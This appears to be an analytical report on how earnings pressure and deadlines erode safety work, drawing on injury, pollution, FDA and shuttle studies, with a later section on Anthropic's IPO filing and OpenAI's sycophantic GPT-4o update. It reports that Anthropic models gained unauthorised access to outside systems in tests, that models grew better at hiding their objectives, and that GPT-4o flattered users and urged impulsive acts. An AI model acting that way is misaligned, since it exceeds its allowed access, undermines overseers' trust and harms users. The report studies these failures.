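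Many of the executives disliked the practices they described. Rajgopal said that chief financial officers "are forced to play the game or risk losing their jobs", according to Duke Fuqua's *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*. That sounds like the trap in Stein's model, though it is also a convenient belief for executives to hold.

### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

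Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether pressure to meet earnings forecasts affects workplace injuries. They could not observe this pressure directly, so they identified companies whose profit per share matched analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents. Many of these companies had probably worked hard to meet the forecast. The comparison group had missed the forecast or beaten it by more than two cents.

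The injury records came from the US workplace safety regulator and included more than 35,000 yearly reports from individual factories, warehouses and shops at 868 companies from 2002 to 2011. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives median rates of 4.24 injuries per 100 workers at companies that just met the forecast and 3.69 at the others. After allowing for other differences, Caskey and Ozel put the increase at roughly 12%, with estimates from 5% to 15%.

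Injuries were high at companies that just met their forecasts, but not at companies that beat them easily. This suggests that the cause was not simply a rush of orders, which could help a company meet its forecast and also injure more workers without anyone neglecting safety. Caskey and Ozel found signs of two other causes. At the companies that just met forecasts, injuries rose with output per worker and with cuts to discretionary spending. Companies do not report safety spending separately, so the second result relies on a broad category that includes many other expenses.

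The increase was smaller where injuries cost the company more. Among companies that just met forecasts, injury rates were 4.8% lower in states with expensive insurance for injured workers, and more than 6% lower where unions were strong. They were also lower at companies that relied on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Caskey and Ozel suggest that such costs make it harder for managers to overlook safety (*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Making a company bear a larger share of the harm, *s* in the release formula, therefore seems to protect workers even when the pressure for profit stays the same.

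### Pollution and other people's costs

Pollution, unlike workplace injuries, can harm people with no connection to the company. In *Gone with the wind*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) studied sulphur dioxide emissions from individual Chinese factories between 2003 and 2012. Factories whose parent companies just met or beat forecasts emitted 0.26 kilograms more for every 1,000 yuan of output, almost 27% above the average for factories that emitted the gas.

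Sulphur dioxide suits this kind of saving because a factory can switch off the scrubbers that remove it and switch them on again before an inspection. In Corporate Knights' *When companies massage the books, the environment takes a hit*, two of the researchers explain that a company might prefer this to cutting research or advertising because those cuts would hurt its own future, while dirty air harms its neighbours. The effect was stronger where environmental enforcement was weak and weaker in closely watched places, such as cities that hosted events for the 2008 Olympics.

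The pattern also appears in the United States. UCLA Anderson Review reports that American companies released about 15% more toxins when they just met forecasts than when they missed or beat them by a wide margin.

These results don't show that impatience alone causes the harm. A profit target makes a manager look for quick savings, and the ones that cost the company least are those whose harm falls on other people. An AI company would therefore be more likely to cut tests for dangers to outsiders than tests for faults that annoy customers.

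### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and in return has promised to review most applications within a fixed time. The limit for an ordinary drug was twelve months at first and ten after 1997, and the limit for a priority drug was six. The agency had to meet these limits for 90% of applications or risk losing money that paid for its staff.

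The deadlines clearly affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug that was still waiting was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such peak before 1992. When the limit for ordinary drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak in their approvals moved too.

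The claim that the deadlines also made drugs less safe has been much more controversial. In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had a serious safety problem, meaning that the FDA withdrew them or gave them a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label. The figure for other drugs was 3%.

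The FDA said its records showed different approval dates from the study's. Janet Woodcock, its head of drug evaluation, said the "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that her deputy, Douglas Throckmorton, said the agency approved the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the study's comparison group should have been small.

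Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* reports that in the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a serious problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. The risk was now three times as high, down from nearly five times. These percentages come to only about 13 and 11 drugs, which is why a handful of missed warnings changed the result so much.

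The later paper by Carpenter and colleagues covered 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007 and controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. The odds of a later black box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. But difficult drugs take longer to review, so they are more likely to reach the deadline, and they may be more dangerous whenever the agency approves them. The controls reduce this problem but don't remove it. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, has co-written two analyses that challenge the original result.

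Carpenter and colleagues' explanation of the FDA's incentives would fit many companies. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the punishment is quick and certain, while a poor decision may do some damage to the agency's reputation years later. The researchers suspect that the last stages of the work suffer most, when reviewers settle the warnings on the label and the plans for managing known risks.

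### Deadlines that nobody set

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found the same rush before dates with no official importance. In records from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators issued 18.6% of their drug approvals in December, more than twice the share of an average month. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

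None of the regulators had a quota for the calendar year. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so an agency trying to improve its figures would hurry then rather than in December. Cohen and colleagues think officials like to finish pending work before a break.

Patients and doctors reported about 20% more harmful effects from drugs approved in December than from comparable drugs. The American estimate is imprecise, and with all the controls its margin of error just reaches zero, but the European estimate is firmer. The drugs approved in December were no more novel than the rest. Companies also did not seem to be timing their worst drugs to reach reviewers when they were tired, because drugs due for a decision in December, whether or not they got one then, caused no extra harm.

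Cohen and colleagues based their estimate of the harm on 77 December approvals a year in the United States and Europe and about 1,200 reported harmful effects for a typical drug. A 20% increase would add about 18,500 reports. If 7.6% of these were deaths, as in the American data, the rush would cause about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raise the figure to 9,000. The calculation counts every reported death as caused by the drug, though some surely were not, and leaves out patients who benefited from earlier approval. If regulators are generally too cautious, some haste might do good, though there would be no reason to limit it to December.

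This study matters for AI because it rules out most other explanations. The officials earned nothing from an approval and had no rival about to approve the same drug first, so an ordinary wish to finish by a certain date seems to have been enough to produce the effect.

### How an exception becomes normal

After an accident, investigators can sometimes trace the decisions that led to it. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed on an unusually cold morning. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised the US space agency, NASA, not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers questioned their reasoning, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

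A presidential commission found that pressure to fly more often had contributed to the 1986 Challenger disaster. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year. This made it easy to believe that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find that people had knowingly gambled with safety, but in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she concluded that they had followed the rules throughout and that few of them thought they were trading safety for speed. Hot gas first damaged one of the shuttle's seals in 1981. The original design did not allow for this, but engineers studied the damage, decided that enough of the seal remained, and approved the next flight. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed less alarming, and engineers came to expect some of it. Vaughan called this the normalisation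 of deviance.

The engineers also argued their case badly, because they compared temperatures mainly for flights on which the seals had been damaged. When the commission later looked at all the flights, it found seal damage on all four at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Thiokol already had these figures, but nobody put them together in the few hours available.

The schedule still matters in Vaughan's account. NASA normally expected engineers to prove that a launch was safe, but that night they felt they had to prove it was unsafe. Doubts that are hard to quantify are easier to overrule when a launch is already planned.

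In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* and its crew of seven after insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and damaged a wing. Foam had hit shuttles for years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. After a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, they asked for an explanation but set the deadline after the next shuttle flight. They then moved the deadline to after *Columbia*'s launch as well.

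The Columbia Accident Investigation Board connected this partly to NASA's promise to launch a major section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date, and grounding the shuttle to fix the foam would have put it at risk. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers turned them down. By then, people who thought the foam was dangerous had to argue against both the schedule and a record of many safe landings.

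### Why skipped maintenance looks like success

Repenning and Sterman, who study how organisations change over time, explain in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001) why organisations can keep neglecting safety work without ever deciding to abandon it. In their model, output depends on the hours people spend producing and on the condition of their equipment, skills and procedures, which gets worse unless somebody spends time on maintenance.

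A hypothetical team works 100 hours a week, 80 on production and 20 on maintenance, and makes 80 units. Without any maintenance, its equipment would lose 5% of its remaining capability each month, and 20 hours a week is just enough to prevent this. The team then moves 10 hours from maintenance to production to meet a target.

| Time since the cut | Capability | Weekly output |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 100% | 80 |
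| At once | 100% | 90 |
| 6 months | 87% | 78 |
| 12 months | 77% | 70 |
| 24 months | 65% | 59 |

Output rises immediately by an eighth and doesn't fall below its old level for five months. Over the first six months the team makes about 5% more than it otherwise would have, so a manager promoted at that point leaves with an excellent record. If the successor restored the 10 hours after a year, output would first fall from 70 to 62, which a team already missing its targets would find hard to accept.

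Repenning and Sterman add that managers often learn the wrong lesson. They push people to work harder, output rises, and they conclude that the staff had been slacking. When output later falls, they push again. Managers can do this without discounting the future steeply, because they can connect the gain to their decision more easily than the later loss.

An AI company might do the same with its safety tests. If staff stop building reusable tests to finish testing the current model by hand, that model launches sooner, but the next launch starts with worse tools.

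### Is short-termism really a large problem?

Some economists doubt that pressure from investors does much damage overall. Steven Kaplan, in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), pointed out that people had been warning about American short-termism for almost forty years. If companies had been neglecting the future, their profits should have suffered by now, but profits were close to record levels as a share of the economy. Venture capital funds should also have done very well by backing the projects that large companies ignored, yet their returns since the late 1990s had been unremarkable.

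Mark Roe, a law professor, makes a similar case in *Missing the Target* (2022). American companies' research spending had risen, and investors had put enormous values on technology companies whose profits were years away. Investment in buildings and equipment had weakened, but it had also weakened in countries where the stock market has less influence. Even impatient investors may support long-term projects. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that a share price can rise as soon as a company announces an investment, so traders can profit without waiting for the results.

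These are good arguments against the idea that companies neglect the future in general, but they are much weaker when applied to safety. Research spending is visible in company accounts, and Stein expected managers to protect what investors could see. High profits don't count against the pollution studies either, since a company that passes the costs of its pollution on to its neighbours should be more profitable. Roe distinguishes the two problems and attributes much of the environmental damage to companies' ability to pass on costs rather than to short horizons.

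Attention from the stock market can protect workers. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found fewer injuries at companies with more analyst coverage. Those companies invested more in safety, and their managers were more likely to discuss it with investors. This need not contradict Caskey and Ozel, because a company can be safer under scrutiny in most years and still compromise safety in a quarter when it is about to miss a forecast.

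Comparisons of public and private companies have also produced mixed results. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) found that private American companies invested more than similar public ones and responded more strongly to new opportunities, as one would expect if the stock market made managers short-sighted. But Gilje and Taillard (2016) found that among natural gas producers, public companies expanded faster when gas became more valuable because they could raise money more easily.

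UCLA Anderson Review describes research that found injuries fell in the two years after private equity firms bought public companies. This may be because the companies no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts, but the new owners also planned to resell the companies and wanted to show buyers a clean safety record.

### What carries over to AI companies?

The earnings studies don't apply directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, which grew up as private companies without quarterly forecasts to meet. Stein expected start-ups to feel less pressure because their current profits reveal little about their future. If α is zero in the earlier example, the return the manager demands falls from 47% to 22%. Stein also quotes a joke that young technology companies start worrying about current earnings only when those earnings turn positive.

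A private company can still depend on what investors think of it this year. In Stein's model, π can also represent the need to issue new shares, and AI companies have had to raise very large sums. Debt can have a similar effect. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), as summarised by UCLA Anderson Review, found higher injury rates at companies with more debt or less cash. For an AI company, the relevant comparison may therefore be between the months before and after a funding round.

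Managers at AI companies would also have different targets. Aghion and Stein (2008) describe companies that pursue either growth or profit margins, whichever investors are emphasising. AI investors have mostly emphasised growth, so managers would try to protect user numbers, revenue growth and high benchmark rankings. A new model can improve all three at once. Spending less on testing would barely affect these measures, but finishing it sooner would help because the model could launch earlier.

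The research on deadlines is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on shareholders. OpenAI's testers had a week for GPT-4o because the company had already set the launch date, and the drug studies suggest this is a common way for reviews to weaken. The studies also offer another explanation for the four AI launches of November 2025, which all came in the two and a half weeks before Thanksgiving. Companies may have been racing each other, or their staff may have wanted to finish before the holiday. Researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether launches cluster before holidays in years when rivals have nothing ready.

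AI differs most from other industries in the kind of harm it risks. Injuries and side effects are common enough to count, so insurers can price them and researchers can detect an increase of 12%. Nobody has past data on how often AI models help to start epidemics, so an AI company has to rely mainly on its own record of safe releases. Such a record can prove little. The space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger*, but 24 successes are statistically compatible with a risk as high as about 12% per flight. An AI company that has released 24 models without a catastrophe can't rule out a similar risk for the next one, and it has even less reason for confidence if that model can do things the earlier ones could not.

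## What do AI companies tell investors about safety delays?

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a prospectus that lists what could go wrong, and investors can sue if the prospectus misleads them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and the company amended it several times before its shares began trading on 19 November. The filing contains both warnings about what Anthropic's models might do and figures that help show what a delay would cost.

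### When Anthropic might hold a model back

Anthropic told investors that it decides case by case whether to develop and release a model. Before each release, its Frontier Red Team studies model abilities that could help cyberattackers. The results may lead the company to delay the model, restrict access or keep it from general use, according to Sharma's *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026). Anthropic didn't promise to take any of these steps. If a launch slips and the shares fall, investors can't easily claim that the company hid the possibility, so the disclosure makes a delay legally safer without making it more likely.

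Anthropic's success depends largely on having the best models, and it warned investors that their capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as Mills reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). The company also said it might not notice a sharp acceleration "until after it has occurred", as quoted by the blogger P. M. Carpenter in *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (2026).

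A week later, Anthropic added a more specific warning in its first amendment. It said it might "imminently" meet its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which would trigger extra safety rules, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Unlike a general safety warning, which most companies could copy from another prospectus, this one is specific to Anthropic. Anthropic announced its pause in the same month.

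Anthropic said that one safety measure, stricter enforcement of its rules against misuse, could slow its growth. It estimated that customers who broke those rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Revenue for those months was $33.2 billion, according to CNBC figures in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), so these customers brought in about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Enforcement would reduce profit by less than that, because Anthropic spends money serving these customers and some would change their behaviour instead of leaving. The estimate also means that Anthropic earned substantial revenue from use it forbade, though no company can detect every breach immediately.

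Anthropic also lost sales because of government restrictions, rather than its own tests. In June the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to ensure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic warned investors that the same thing could happen again.

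### Does a reputation for safety pay?

Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand and advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards ever slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. This is a sensible test because a company can easily keep a reputation for caution as long as its safeguards don't reduce sales.

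A reputation for safety can also drive customers away. Anthropic warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). It had already lost an important customer, the American government, after refusing to allow every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the models, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

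This dispute is better evidence that Anthropic will give up sales than anything the company wrote about its principles. But the dispute was about how a customer could use the models, not when to release them.

### Catastrophe and the limits of insurance

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence, which is more guarded than the many headlines saying Anthropic had warned that its products might threaten humanity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, Nolan notes, but readers could not tell from the sentence in the prospectus whether the company's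 leaders thought the chance was 20% or one in a million.

Anthropic stated more firmly that people had already bypassed its safeguards and that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals or trying to evade oversight.

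The company also expects testing to become harder. Its models have become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline". If it does, each week of testing would reduce the danger less.

Anthropic warned that an AI catastrophe could do more damage than any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover. This limits the company's share of harm, *s*, because victims can't collect more than Anthropic and its insurers have. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) gave Anthropic's expected value at listing as $1.5 trillion. Even if the company could hand over all of that after a disaster that did $10 trillion of damage, *s* would be 0.15 before insurance. In practice it would be far lower, because the disaster would probably destroy most of the company's value.

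### What a week of delay might cost Anthropic

The table gives Anthropic's results for 2026, from Rijo. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic took in $5.4 billion more revenue in the third quarter than in the second, or roughly $400 million more a week. If new models brought in all of that increase, each week of delay would have cost the company about that much. The loss would be smaller if older models also won new customers, and larger if customers would have left for rivals during the delay.

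Some evidence suggests that customers respond quickly to model quality. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames this partly on customers' dislike of several Anthropic models and on the strength of GPT-6 Astra. However, Astra went on sale only in the last month of the quarter, and fast-growing companies usually slow down eventually. Price cuts and contractual discounts also took about $600 million off the quarter's growth, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

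### Why fixed computing bills make waiting harder

By 2 November Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, but its customers can cut their use fairly quickly.

Fixed payments raise the cost of delay because the company owes them even if it waits. In the first cost-of-delay example, each week of waiting lost $30 million in sales but saved $15 million in computing, for a net cost of $15 million. If the company has to pay for the computers whether or not it uses them, each week costs the full $30 million. In the release-date example, doubling the cost of delay shortened the best delay by about 7 weeks.

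This calculation assumes that the spare computers have no other use. If Anthropic can train its next model on them, it recovers some of their value. A pause in both training and release removes that option, which makes it particularly expensive under fixed contracts.

Anthropic has a good reason to sign long contracts. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices, and this was the main cause of its operating loss. But short-term capacity is easier to give up, so Anthropic also got some freedom to pause, even if it paid the higher prices only because it had underestimated its needs. It plans to replace that capacity with cheaper long-term contracts, which should improve its profits but make pausing harder.

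Anthropic warned that failing to meet certain obligations could put it in default on others, force it to repay debts early and endanger its access to computers. Managers who feared this would have a reason to protect revenue by skipping another week of testing, even when the testing was worth the lost profit.

### How long could Anthropic afford to wait?

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. Its November offering brought in more. The company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, 97% of them from Anthropic itself and the rest from existing shareholders, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Two days after that filing, it went ahead with 980 million shares at $83, worth about $81 billion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest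 IPO ever* (2026).

Sharma suggests that before a board approves a launch, it should ask the chief financial officer what would happen if the launch were delayed by 90 days. Public figures give a rough answer for Anthropic. Its operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, including a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. If every customer left for 90 days and those other expenses continued at the same rate, the company would use up about $15.5 billion, or 11% of the money available to it in September. Investment in data centres and equipment would add to this. But a delayed launch would cost much less, because Anthropic would still be selling its older models.

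Anthropic could therefore afford to delay a model for several months. In 2023 it promised to manage its finances so that it could make such a pause. Its large reserve removes the danger that waiting would bankrupt it, but it would still lose just as much profit by waiting. The credit line may be less dependable than cash, since lenders often attach conditions that a company in trouble can't meet.

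The reserve looks smaller next to Anthropic's long-term computing commitments. Together with the offering, it comes to about a quarter of them. If Anthropic paid the commitments evenly over 20 years, it would owe $45 billion a year, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. If it had to pay them within ten years, it would owe an average of $90 billion a year. The company would then need to keep growing just to pay for its computers, and a long pause would put that growth at risk.

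The offering may have created pressure to release. Stein's model of short-termism predicts such pressure when a company is about to issue shares. *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites three unnamed sources who said that in September Anthropic was considering launching a new model before the listing to counter OpenAI's momentum. Amodei had just called for the whole industry to slow down. But the company may have had a model nearly ready anyway, and considering a launch does not mean it cut tests short.

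### How much can a warning to investors prove?

The risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing run to about 69,800 words. Mills compares them with 15,600 words in Meta's prospectus and 50,400 in the prospectus of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company. The length is weak evidence of unusual concern. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out that companies commonly list many risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

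An extra warning does a company little harm, while leaving one out could lose it a lawsuit. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have recommended a passage on catastrophe whether its executives thought a catastrophe likely or almost impossible. Similarly, a company could tell investors that it might delay a model whether it would accept a year's delay or none at all. To learn how a company weighs revenue against safety, investors would need to see what it did when the two conflicted.

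The State of AI gives more weight to the filing. It argues that for years Anthropic could discuss existential risk with little downside, because the warnings set it apart as the careful company. In a prospectus, management is legally liable for what it tells prospective investors.

Liability gives a company a strong reason to get its facts right. It could mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. This may be why Anthropic wrote that people "have been" getting around its safeguards, not just that they might. Liability also makes its figures for computing commitments and rule-breaking customers more reliable.

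But this liability protects people who buy shares, not people harmed by a model. A company that accurately describes a danger before taking the risk has told investors what they needed to know. The law therefore gives companies a stronger reason to be honest about a reckless release than to avoid one.

Liability can also discourage a company from being honest about risk outside its investor filings. Chakravorti notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that Anthropic warned its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A company that worried only about lawsuits would warn its investors thoroughly and tell everyone else as little as possible.

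### What the critics found missing

Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues that Anthropic accounted for the harm AI could do to its shareholders but not the harm its products could do to everyone else. For example, it mentioned people's overreliance on AI only once and never mentioned workers losing their skills. In terms of the release formula, Anthropic described only the part of the harm it might have to pay for, *s* times the total.

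This is to be expected in a document for investors. Some of Chakravorti's examples also come from other organisations' systems, such as a Dutch algorithm that wrongly flagged people for fraud. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says these disclosures describe Anthropic's efforts rather than results, and proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement". It would be more useful for judging release decisions if it included estimates of harm made before each launch.

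Other critics object to how much Anthropic leaves to its own judgement. Experts in Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the company has wide freedom to decide how to measure the public benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come if the public benefit became costly. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, said investors either trust the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to balance society's interests or they don't.

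The same freedom could protect directors who give up revenue to delay a model, though it doesn't force them to delay. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter, whose directors would have breached their duties if they had refused Elon Musk's very high offer because they distrusted him. A public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates the danger, despite the attention its warnings received. In his reading, Anthropic played down both the risk and its willingness to accept real costs for safety because it wanted to seem as much like a normal company as possible. He also notes that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if that fails. The filing's guarded sentence on catastrophe supports his view, at least when compared with Amodei's own estimate.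 But if a company is more willing to delay a release than it tells investors, those who buy its shares may not be prepared for the cost.

### What other companies have disclosed

OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that it filed a draft confidentially and will probably list its shares next year. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. They show revenue of $13.1 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. A company losing that much depends heavily on investors' goodwill, so a delay that disappointed them could seriously damage it. These figures are a year older than Anthropic's, so OpenAI's position may have changed.

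OpenAI has told the public that tighter security delayed its research, but investors would also need to know how much money this cost.

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are harder to compare because they earn most of their money from other products. SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June, also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. A company generally has to tell investors about events large enough to matter to the business. A six-week delay to a model could be important for Anthropic but barely noticeable in Alphabet's results. Investors could compare the companies more fairly if each reported which launches it delayed for safety, for how long, and how much revenue it thought it lost.

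## What happened when models were released quickly?

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company gave an unusually detailed account of what went wrong, publishing a short explanation the day after it began withdrawing the update and a longer one three days later. Journalists have since interviewed the staff involved. Outsiders know much less about other quick releases of 2025 and 2026, and some claims about them are still only allegations.

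### The update that flattered its users

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, since May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. For the April 2025 update, engineers combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, and a new reward signal, which is a score that the model learns to raise during training. The new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

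Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, so training on their clicks probably made the problem worse. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

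Before the launch, OpenAI checked the update in four ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious people, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the versions tried |
| Trial with a small group of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |
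| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

None of the checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged it. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the launch process. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

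OpenAI then had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had scored well. It released the update because trial users had liked the model, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

### How quickly OpenAI withdrew it

OpenAI began releasing the update to users on Thursday 24 April and finished by Friday. It watched the response for two days and concluded on Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

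This is about as fast as a company can repair a model, and OpenAI could do it only because it ran GPT-4o on its own servers. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a fault that lasted a few days could still affect many of them.

The fix was also incomplete. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman had said were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. This choice looks more like a deliberate trade-off than the original launch, because OpenAI now knew about the fault. OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o with a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August.

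### How specific was the warning?

OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from a team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought the new version was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

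In both accounts, testers had doubts and OpenAI gave more weight to the results of the user trial. Neither account settles whether the testers had named the problem, because OpenAI was explaining its own error and the newspaper relied partly on anonymous employees. If they had named it, OpenAI could have written a test for it before launching, but if they had only a vague sense that something was off, the company's mistake was to give too little weight to weak evidence.

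An earlier sign of trouble came in March, when Altman and other leaders received a burst of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations but not for signs of psychological distress, so it had no count of such cases to weigh against the update's good results.

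### The role of user-engagement targets

OpenAI says the trial users liked the update. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that those users were also more likely to come back every day. By then, users' return rate had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

This does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knowingly accepted flattery to increase use. People also return to a product because it helps them, as an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out. But a manager who would never ask for a flattering model could still choose one by picking the version that did best in the trial.

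OpenAI already had a reason to be careful with this measure. In late 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, but either way, frequent use could be a sign of trouble as well as satisfaction.

Averages from a small trial also hide rare harms. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users, for example, would include about seven such users. Their experience would barely change the average, and some of them might have given the flattering version a high rating.

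The pressure to increase use continued after the update failed. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He said the safer model was not connecting with users. An attached memo included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The memo is evidence of what managers wanted that autumn, but not of why they approved the update six months earlier.

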